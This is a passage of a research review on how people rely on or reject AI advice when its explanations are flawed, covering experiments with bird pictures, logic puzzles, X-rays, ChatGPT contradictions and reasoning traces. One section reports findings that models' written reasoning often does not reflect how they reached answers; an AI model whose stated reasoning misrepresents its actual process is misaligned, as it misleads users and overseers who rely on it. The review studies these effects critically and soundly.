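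Whether mismatched pictures help experts overall depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. By the figures in the table, the pictures led to 16 fewer right answers for every hundred cases where the expert was wrong and the AI right, and 28 more for every hundred where the expert was right and the AI wrong. At these rates, the pictures would do more harm than good if the AI were right in more than about 64 percent of such cases.

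The AI was right about 86 percent of the pictures the researchers chose from, so it would probably exceed that figure in ordinary use. Mismatched pictures, however, would probably accompany wrong answers more often in ordinary use. The researchers had made them equally common with right and wrong answers, so participants could not use a mismatch to judge whether the AI was right. Those who treated it as a warning were following a rule that may work well elsewhere.

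This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people reject an AI's answer along with its explanation, but it is still an inference, because nobody asked the participants, for each bird, whether they had used the pictures.

### Right answers with irrelevant reasons

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues set out to study how a poor explanation may lead someone to reject a right answer. They call this the XAI halo effect, because a bad impression of the explanation spreads to the answer. They distinguish it from the white-box paradox, in which a convincing explanation may lead someone to accept a wrong answer.

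Twenty-two students on a master's course in artificial intelligence were given 19 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw an answer and explanation from a mock-up of ChatGPT, then chose one of four options. The mock-up answered 13 puzzles correctly, giving sound reasons for seven and irrelevant ones for six. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong. The mock-up correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

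The researchers had written these answers in advance and varied factual accuracy. No model produced the answers, so the experiment could not test whether the reasons matched a model's actual reasoning. Students were significantly less accurate when right answers came with irrelevant reasons, and the effect was large. If we picked one score at random from each condition, the score from the condition with sound reasons would be higher about 79 percent of the time. The students' confidence did not fall significantly.

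Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the students did not realise the reasons were misleading, and were so satisfied with them that they failed to check the answers. This cannot fully explain the students' errors, because the answers given with those reasons were right, and a student who accepted them without checking would have got full marks. The errors must have come from students who chose a different answer from the one the AI recommended.

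Some students may have done so because they saw that the explanation made no sense and rejected the answer too, which would be abandonment and would fit the halo effect. Others may have believed the explanation and followed it to a different option. Their unchanged confidence doesn't show which happened, since people can be just as sure of an answer they worked out themselves. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the students what they thought of each explanation.

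The study was also small, and the sound and irrelevant reasons came with different puzzles, so part of the gap could reflect the puzzles themselves. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap, because the puzzles with irrelevant reasons were easier. The least accurate students seemed to suffer most, as the non-experts did with the bird pictures, but this comparison used only the top and bottom quarters of a class of 22.

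### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A person can also accept a correct answer but learn something false from the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) call this a misinformation effect in *Don't be Fooled*. In their experiment, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI that explained its advice in writing. Some explanations of correct advice were wrong, so the fault was again in factual accuracy.

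Incorrect explanations lowered people's performance while they were working with the AI. They also lowered it afterwards, when people classified buildings alone, which the researchers attribute to flawed reasoning learned from the explanations. As a hypothetical example, a student might read that a church is Gothic because of its round arches. The church is Gothic, so the student would classify it correctly, but would then misjudge the next building with round arches, which are typical of the older Romanesque style.

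At least some participants must have kept using the incorrect explanations, since people can't learn a false rule from an explanation they ignored or dismissed. This matters for measuring abandonment, because a count of how often people accept correct advice would record the student's first answer as a success. Similarly, if the screener rightly declines an applicant but the chart cites the wrong factor, the loan officer may start looking for that factor in other files.

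The bird study could not detect this kind of harm because it did not test people again on their own afterwards. Non-experts who read the false descriptions accepted right answers almost as often as those who read true ones. Their decisions alone therefore suggest little harm, but some of them may have come away with the false belief that cerulean warblers have grey heads.

### People who kept their own answers

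Two years before their experiment on predicting university dropout, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested explanations with no fidelity in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They asked 80 people to read the lyrics and hear 20 seconds of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, then judge whether each had finished first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers.

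Half of the participants saw only the predictions, and the other half also read an explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though that line had influenced it most. They also chose the predictions themselves, instead of using a model, so that exactly half were right and they contradicted each participant on a little under half of the songs.

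People rarely switched to the AI's answer, doing so in about 8 percent of disagreements with or without an explanation. Ten people in the group without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven in the group with explanations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

People went back to their own judgement whether or not they were given an explanation, so the empty explanations can't have been the cause. Nor did people generally recognise that the explanations were empty. Of the 23 who commented on them, most found them at least somewhat plausible, and several of these added that the AI did not have enough information to judge the songs.

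Participants had been told that the AI used only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo. One person noticed that individually plausible explanations contradicted one another, which is hard to see when reading them one at a time.

Keeping their own answers was sensible for these participants, whatever their reasons. The AI was right about 50 percent of the songs, while participants working alone were right about 63 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other. The more accurate group, which later saw explanations, had also spent longer on its first answers. These differences could explain why it was slightly less willing to switch.

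Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may have become attached to answers they had already given. That is possible, but answering first doesn't always have this effect. The non-expert birders also answered first, and then switched to most of the AI's right answers. They had been guessing, whereas most people feel able to judge a pop song.

### People who followed the AI anyway

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used saliency maps that were much easier to recognise as wrong. They asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants also saw a model's estimate, and some of those participants saw a map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced the estimate.

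The estimates always came from the same model, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw maps from that model, which mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Another saw maps from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with age, so the maps often highlighted the background. A third group saw random blotches near the edge of the picture. The second and third groups' maps therefore lacked fidelity to the model that made the estimates.

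| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and the model's own map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and another model's map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 |

The model's estimate made people's guesses more accurate, but the maps made no significant difference to accuracy or to how close the guesses were to the estimate. Chu and colleagues call this closeness "trust", though it measures reliance. The small differences between the maps were in the expected direction, and the results don't rule out that random maps moved guesses up to about a year and a half further from the estimate. But if people had treated a map of the wall as a serious warning, the experiment would probably have detected it.

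Participants also rated the maps fairly similarly. On a seven-point scale of how understandable and reasonable they were, the model's own maps scored 5.4, the other model's 5.1 and the random ones 4.7. Calling the model "Pat", giving it a cartoon face and describing it as a fallible teammate lowered the average error to 8.0 years, the same as with the most faithful maps.

Unlike most of the other experiments, this one recorded some people describing how they dropped an explanation. One participant considered the map if it highlighted an area that might matter, such as the neck or the skin under the eyes, "but if not, I dismissed it." Another dropped the random maps after seeing that they had missed the face, but thought the AI's ages sounded mostly right and "sort of went with" them.

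Following the estimate was reasonable here. The model's average error was 8.5 years, compared with 10.0 for people working alone, and a random map is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. Participants could also judge whether the estimate was believable by looking at the face, without using the map. Relying on the model was dangerous when its estimate was badly wrong, but bad maps did not significantly reduce reliance in those cases either.

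### Chest X-rays and convincing text

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 percent of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

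The AI produced all the explanations, including the incorrect ones. Three radiologists rated them on a seven-point scale from clinically incorrect to correct, and the researchers chose cases that covered the whole range. The researchers state that the ratings measure factual accuracy, which is separate from fidelity. An explanation could score well even if the AI's suggestion was wrong, for instance when the AI described a real shadow on the X-ray but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

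The four formats produced about the same accuracy averaged over all the cases, but differed when the researchers separated the cases by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively accurate text, which made participants about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

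The same tendency to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. People were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a saliency map, because they were less likely to reject the AI's answer over a poor text than over a poor map. Similarly, in the bird study, mismatched pictures led people to reject right answers, but false statements in the text mostly did not.

An explanation was useful when its quality matched the answer's, so that it was accurate when the AI was right and inaccurate when the AI was wrong. Participants were right in about 84 percent of cases with matching text and a matching saliency map, 79 percent with a matching map alone, 76 to 77 percent with matching text alone and 77 percent with no explanation. Mismatched maps lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with no explanation. For example, a map that highlighted the wrong area could make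 someone doubt a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

Accurate explanations therefore do not always lead to better decisions. When the AI is wrong, an explanation with obvious errors protects the user better than a fully accurate one. This does not justify adding errors on purpose, because designers would need to know when the AI was wrong, and they could then correct the answer instead.

Participants ranked text explanations, the format that had misled them, highest overall and saliency maps lowest. They judged the AI with maps to be about 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. They spent about 43 seconds on a case with text, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation, so they seem to have read the text. But they spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, which suggests that errors did not usually prompt them to investigate.

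Kayser and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with the AI and how useful they found each explanation, but not whether they had used it. As in the bird study, it is therefore only an inference that people dropped the explanations.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments by the fault in the explanations, its effect on people's answers and the evidence that people dropped the explanations.

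| Task | Fault in the explanation | Effect on people's answers | Evidence of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | Fidelity, and factual accuracy with it | Predictions fell almost to chance | None |
| Birds, pictures | Mismatch with the AI's answer | Fewer right answers accepted; experts resisted more wrong ones | Inferred from changed answers |
| Birds, text | Factual accuracy | None detected | None |
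| Logic puzzles | Factual accuracy | Fewer right answers | Inferred from accuracy, but ambiguous |
| Architecture | Factual accuracy | Fewer right answers, including later without the AI | Suggests that some people kept using them |
| Songs | Fidelity | None detected | People kept their own answers even without an explanation |
| Ages | Fidelity | None detected | Some people described it |
| Chest X-rays | Factual accuracy | Depended on whether the AI was right, especially with maps | Inferred from agreement with the AI |

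People have a better chance of noticing faults in factual accuracy than faults in fidelity, because they can compare a statement about a bird with the bird. But the table doesn't establish that they respond only to faults in accuracy, because the two experiments on decisions that varied fidelity also differed from the rest in other ways. In both, people could judge the answer fairly well without the explanation, by listening to the song or looking at the face.

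It matters whether people can see the flaw. Participants in the curve study could not tell that a highlight had shifted nine points to one side, nor could the Eurovision audience tell that a line of lyrics had been chosen at random. But the age study found that even a visible flaw does not always change a decision. Users who see a wall highlighted can tell that something is wrong with the map, but not whether the person in the photograph is 40 or 50. Three pictures of the wrong bird, by contrast, suggest that the identification itself may be wrong.

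Knowledge affects whether people notice a flaw in an explanation and what they can do about it. Mismatched pictures encouraged the expert birders to return to their own answers. The non-experts could see the same mismatch, but most of them could only guess if they rejected the AI's answer. Knowledge can also lead people to reject a correct answer because its explanation is bad.

The form of an explanation matters partly because it determines how much knowledge the user needs. In both the bird study and the X-ray study, written explanations hid errors better than pictures, perhaps because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Saliency maps affected doctors, but Chu and colleagues detected no effect on people guessing ages. Doctors know roughly where in the lungs to look for a particular disease, so the location of the highlight is informative to them, whereas most people don't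 know where in a face to look to tell 40 from 50.

When people saw the AI's answer may matter less than it seems to. People judging songs and birds answered first on their own, while those judging ages and X-rays usually saw the AI's answer straight away. Chu and colleagues tested the effect of this order by asking one group to guess ages before seeing the AI's estimate and again afterwards. That group's average error was 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 years for people who saw the estimate from the start.

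The loan officer's red bar for employment stability resembles the mismatched bird pictures. It conflicts with a fact in the file, the officer knows enough about lending to see the conflict, and the chart has only a few bars, so the conflict is hard to miss. Under these conditions, people seem most likely to drop an explanation and reject the answer with it, even if the answer is right. If the chart had instead shown a red bar for high debt, which the model never used, and the applicant did have large debts, the officer would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

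## Contradictions in explanations written by language models

Suppose the bank replaces the loan officer's chart with a paragraph written by a language model. The paragraph recommends declining the application because of unstable employment, but two sentences later it mentions the applicant's eleven years with one employer. The officer no longer needs to check the file to see that something is wrong, because both contradictory statements are in the text.

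Written explanations can contradict themselves, which a chart of feature scores can hardly do, though a chart can conflict with the file or with another chart. Readers who know little about the subject may notice that two sentences can't both be true just by reading carefully. But in the bird and X-ray experiments, readers missed more errors with written explanations than with pictures, probably because they had to know the truth to see that a sentence was false.

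An attribution program probes the model to estimate what influenced its output. When a language model explains an answer, it gives reasons to believe the answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" in this second sense, to mean the details that support an answer, without assuming that they reflect how the model reached it.

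### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Recent tests suggest that this text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 whose titles give their main findings, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They also cite experiments in which models reached right answers after writing traces that had no clear meaning for a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, which puts users a further step away from the model's process.

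Users often assume that a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. Of 16 people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed in June 2024, nine thought ChatGPT's responses did this at least partly, especially when it cited sources or worked through a maths problem in steps. Three strongly disagreed. One of them thought developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that "look like an explanation" because people find those useful.

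Palod and colleagues showed participants answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and asked whether the text beside each answer had helped them understand how the AI reached it. Participants said yes for 57 percent of R1's own reasoning traces, but for 83 percent of arguments that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to support R1's answers. V3 had no access to R1's process, so participants were rating how plausible the text seemed, even though the question was about how R1 had reached its answers.

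### Watching people use ChatGPT

The same 16 people had each used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to answer three questions while thinking aloud. Two questions were factual, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and the third was a maths puzzle. They could send as many follow-up messages as they liked, but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of those. It gave no answer in the remaining case. People were slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a scale of 1 to 7) than when they accepted a right one (5.97).

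Some participants noticed contradictions. One response stated that Paris had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Another participant asked whether Tesla had presented its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and arrived at the right answer.

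People who noticed a contradiction often questioned ChatGPT further instead of dropping its explanation. A chat makes this easy, whereas the loan officer can't ask a chart follow-up questions. But one participant who saw that ChatGPT was inconsistent on simple questions trusted it less and submitted a different answer.

More conversation generally did not help much. In a second round, participants repeated the tasks with a list of suggested prompts, including one that asked ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

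### The Brazil question

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one prepared response per question from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its responses included an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so that participants would need help.

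For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT (again GPT-4o) to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. None of these explanations could describe how the model had reached its answer, because the researchers had supplied it. The experiment therefore tested how readers respond to factual and logical errors, and can't show how they respond when an explanation misrepresents the model's reasoning.

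| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When no sources were shown, explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5. They also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65 percent of people who saw only its answer had one, compared with 28 percent of those who also saw an explanation.

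The researchers read the 12 explanations of wrong answers and found that three contradicted themselves. One defended the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Another defended the claim that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. The third defended the claim that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, but mentioned that echidnas lay eggs.

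People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it did not, a statistically significant difference. Nineteen people wrote afterwards that they had rejected some of Theta's answers because of contradictions. One worked out that Brazil's share was "closer to 50%".

The Brazil response also falls outside the theorem by Chen, Feng and colleagues about users with no knowledge of the task. The theorem assumes that the model has already made the best use of any information in its explanation, but here the text defends the wrong answer even though a reader can get the right one from it by dividing 213 by 430.

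### Limits of the result

Most people who read a contradictory explanation still agreed with the wrong answer, about as often as people who saw no explanation. Kim and colleagues describe overreliance as lower with a contradictory explanation (69.7 percent) than with none (73.2 percent), but the gap of 3.5 points may be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 8 points either way, by a rough calculation that treats every response as independent. A consistent explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by about 10 points. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but it isn't clear that they reduced agreement any further.

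The researchers also did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions arose on their own in explanations for three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable even without them.

A third problem is that no explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a right answer. Three cases are too few to establish that contradictions are a sign of error. If contradictions were equally common with right and wrong answers, all three would still occur with wrong answers about one time in nine.

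Two of the same researchers helped run a follow-up that added the random assignment missing from the earlier study. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 604 people the same set of questions in August 2025 and randomly assigned contradictions to both right and wrong answers. One response, for example, included the correct statement that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, along with a claim that diving was banned there. People agreed with Theta 85.2 percent of the time when its response was consistent and 62.3 percent when it was not.

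Contradictory explanations therefore lead to less reliance than consistent ones, and the difference is larger than the first experiment suggested. But every response included an explanation, so it is unclear whether people rely less on a response with a contradictory explanation than on one with no explanation. The text again came from GPT-4o, so this confirms the result with new participants but not with a newer model. People who first watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines agreed with contradictory responses even less often, 57 percent of the time. Videos that presented the models as tools or companions had no such effect.

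In this follow-up, contradictions were equally common with right and wrong answers, so people could not use them to tell whether Theta was right. The main analysis did not test whether agreement fell by different amounts for right and wrong answers. If it fell by about the same amount for both, the contradictions led people to reject roughly as many right answers as wrong ones.

### Whether contradictions are a sign of error

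Outside experiments, the value of noticing a contradiction depends on how often contradictions accompany wrong answers. There is some reason to think they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. A model that defends a false claim with true facts is likely to mention a fact that conflicts with the claim, as in the Brazil response. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared models' explanations with the words that simple, transparent classifiers use as evidence. Explanations of wrong predictions contained more words that the classifiers associated with a competing answer, and fewer that supported the answer given. This fits the idea that contradictions are more common with wrong answers, although these explanations may not have contradicted themselves outright.

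Other contradictions come from mistakes that a model could make whichever answer it was supporting. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) examined inconsistent responses to questions about simple relations, such as which of two events came first. Sometimes a model gave different dates for the same event. Sometimes, when asked how A related to B, it worked out how B related to A, then switched the names back without reversing the relation. Models also favoured some answers, such as "before" over "after".

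If the loan officer's paragraph gives unstable employment as the reason and then mentions eleven years in one job, the model may have worded the explanation wrongly and based the recommendation on something else, such as debt. The contradiction shows that at least one sentence is false, but not which one or whether the recommendation depends on it.

### Noticing a contradiction

Some of the people who accepted contradictory responses probably never noticed the contradiction. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such errors. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture and a short text about a moral situation, with a verdict and step-by-step reasoning based on output from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning so that it left out a step, contradicted itself or included an invented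 detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 16% |
| Step left out | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Contradiction | 69% |

About three in ten people missed the contradiction even when a question prompted them to think about errors. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error (41 percent, compared with 47 percent for neutral wording) but hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict.

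Among people who saw edited reasoning of any kind, those who reported an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for those who didn't. People who saw unedited reasoning rated theirs at 4.21, so errors that people missed made little difference. The lower agreement among those who reported an error doesn't prove that noticing an error lowers agreement, since people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read more critically.

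Park and colleagues also checked the unedited reasoning of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common fault was missing steps, the type of error that people notice least. Contradictions, which people notice best, were less common.

### Sources and gut feeling

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than contradictions did. When a response had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People did slightly better than the 50 percent they would have got by always agreeing with Theta, but only with the two responses that included sources.

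Adding an explanation to the sources again raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Based on the figures in the table, sources alone would lead to more right decisions only if the AI were right less than about 57 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI, sources plus an explanation would lead to more right decisions overall, but also to more overreliance when the AI was wrong.

Participants clicked at least one link in about a quarter of the cases that had links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still got the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't.

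The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. In the earlier think-aloud study, by contrast, some of ChatGPT's links did not open or were unrelated to the question, which lowered people's confidence. Even so, across both rounds of that study, people reached a right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of them they did so by checking sources, the most common method.

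In the experiment, 45 people wrote that they overruled Theta because the sources contradicted it. Another 29 overruled it because there were no sources, and 28 because there was no explanation. One participant wrote that, without a way to check, "my gut was my best answer."

Relying on gut feeling is a version of the fallback rule of using one's own judgement. It worked poorly here because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so random guessing would have been more accurate than the typical person's intuition. A missing source was no reason to doubt an answer either, because the researchers had added and removed sources at random. People who reacted to a missing source were applying a rule that may work elsewhere, like the bird experts who treated mismatched pictures as a warning.

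### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Even an explanation that lacks fidelity might help people predict what a model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this by forward simulation with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

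Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test for this gain, and some of it could come from having a second look. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' notes show that, before reading the explanation, many assumed GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. This worked when the new question was almost the same as the old one, so explanations added little in those cases. After reading the explanation, participants often looked for a criterion in it and applied that to the new question. For example, one participant read an explanation that mentioned a US programme providing free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's view of how many pupils can count on a lunch.

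This strategy fails when the explanation doesn't cover what has changed. A participant who had read that something was possible "if all conditions align" could not tell what GPT-4 would answer if one of the conditions changed. When the new question overturned an assumption in the original, people predicted only 36 percent of answers correctly before reading the explanation and 40 percent afterwards, still worse than guessing.

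Explanations also led some people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth say these people latched onto a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. In their example, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth do not count these switches, so the small net gain could be the result of a larger number of changes in both directions.

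The researchers also had AI models make the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one, but only two points for people. On the questions that people had answered, the AI's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Researchers who use a model in place of human readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

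### Traces, summaries and arguments

In an experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues tested R1's full reasoning traces and summaries of them by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as well as the arguments for an answer, or for and against it. When people saw only the answer, they accepted 61 percent of right answers and 53 percent of wrong ones. With a summary, they accepted about 65 and 52 percent, and with a full trace, about 76 and 55 percent.

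Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 47 percent among people who saw only the answer, 42 percent among those who saw traces, and 44 percent among those who saw one-sided arguments. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2, and a 2-point difference means little in groups this small.

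Before seeing each of the AI's answers, participants rated how well they knew the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the answer correctly.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
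| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who already knew the answer did not need an explanation, and they did worst when shown traces or arguments for both sides. The extra material may have made them doubt what they knew, but there were few such cases, and some of the percentages could come from as few as 13 judgements.

People who thought they might solve the problem did best when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Of the answers they accepted, 36 percent were wrong, compared with 51 percent for those who saw only the answer. Summaries helped this group least, perhaps because they leave out the steps that a half-informed reader could check. Palod and colleagues also favour arguments on both sides for people who could not solve the problem at all, but traces gave that group slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust.

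People accepted 36 percent of R1's answers when they found the trace unhelpful and 87 percent when they found it helpful, so they seem to have dropped the answer along with the explanation. This was reasonable, since the reported figures imply that R1 was wrong in about 56 percent of cases with an unhelpful trace and 45 percent of those with a helpful one. But the same figures imply that unhelpful traces were only about 1.3 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. In the earlier calculation, overruling an AI that is right 80 percent of the time made sense only when that ratio was above about 2.7.

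### When readers can check the reasoning

Explanations from language models can help people much more than this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5 percent of its right answers and avoided 27.5 percent of its errors. People who also saw an explanation from a language model agreed with 89.2 percent of the right answers and avoided 47.5 percent of the errors. Accuracy was 48.5 percent without explanations and 72.5 percent with them. These figures imply that the AI alone was right about 60 percent of the time, so people who saw explanations outperformed it.

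One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to judge an argument about it. A careful reader can check each step against the passage, as people in the maze experiments could check the route against the walls. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study couldn't check a claim about the water content of skin against anything on the page, unless the explanation contradicted itself.

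The way a model lays out its reasoning also affects whether people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people read reasoning that GPT-5 (August 2025 version) produced for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They compared six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. For the error-finding task, they planted one wrong calculation or false premise in each of 42 pieces of reasoning.

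Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors when given plain steps. With the preferred formats, they also mistook correct reasoning for errors more often. They trusted explanations in those formats highly and were not very willing to check them.

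## What a bad explanation does to later trust

Suppose the loan officer decides that the red bar for employment stability is nonsense and approves the application. The next morning, the officer gets a recommendation and chart for another applicant and has to decide how far yesterday's doubt applies. The officer might distrust only yesterday's chart, all the charts, the recommendations, or the whole system, including the company that built it. The officer can keep following a screener that is usually right if the doubt is limited to the charts, but may ask the bank to switch it off if the doubt extends to the whole system.

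Trust questionnaires mostly measure trust in the whole system. Some researchers have instead asked people how accurate they think the AI is, which comes closer to measuring trust in its answers.

### Random highlights on tweets

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), 327 people played the role of a social media administrator, and 286 gave usable answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's labels in view. The classifier's accuracy was 97, 76 or 3 percent, depending on the group, and the 3 percent classifier was trained on reversed labels. Some groups also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had influenced the classifier most or words picked at random.

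The researchers checked fidelity by running each classifier on the highlighted words alone. The faithful highlights reproduced at least 97 percent of the original labels. The random ones reproduced 72 to 77 percent, so they still carried some information.

Participants then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. It covers the system's reliability and predictability, but also its developers and the person's general readiness to trust, so it measures trust in the whole system. These were the average scores:

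| Classifier accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Scores within a group had a standard deviation of about half a point, so a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 is noticeable but not dramatic.

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do. Every group with a more accurate classifier reported at least as much trust as every group with a less accurate one. But much of the effect of accuracy comes from including a classifier that was almost always wrong. Without highlights, trust fell by 0.4 points when accuracy dropped from 97 to 76 percent. Adding random highlights to the 76 percent classifier lowered trust by another 0.4 points. Over the range of accuracy that a bank might accept, a nonsensical explanation reduced trust about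 as much as a large loss of accuracy.

With the most accurate classifier, faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones, so low fidelity can't explain that loss of trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that participants expected humanlike reasons and instead saw words that were only statistically associated with offensive tweets. *Don’t Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) similarly argues that an explanation can convey a model's logic accurately and still conflict with human logic. With a classifier that was 76 percent accurate, faithful highlights did not lower trust, perhaps because they helped people see why the classifier made mistakes.

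### What people reported and what they did

Papenmeier and colleagues also compared each person's labels before and after seeing the classifier's, to count how often people gave up a right label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97 percent classifier, people did this in 36 percent of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17 percent with random highlights and 6 percent with none. The group with no highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the classifier's wrong labels.

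The difference between 36 and 6 percent is less certain than it looks. The classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to be misled, and with about 32 people in each group, the difference amounts to perhaps ten people. The paper describes the behavioural results as ambiguous and recommends validating the measure.

Random highlights on the 76 percent classifier seem to have both helped and hurt people's decisions. When a person and the classifier had made the same mistake, people corrected it 19 percent of the time with random highlights and 5 percent of the time with none, perhaps because a strange explanation prompted them to look again. But when the classifier was right and the person had been wrong, people accepted the correction 19 percent of the time with random highlights and 33 percent of the time with none.

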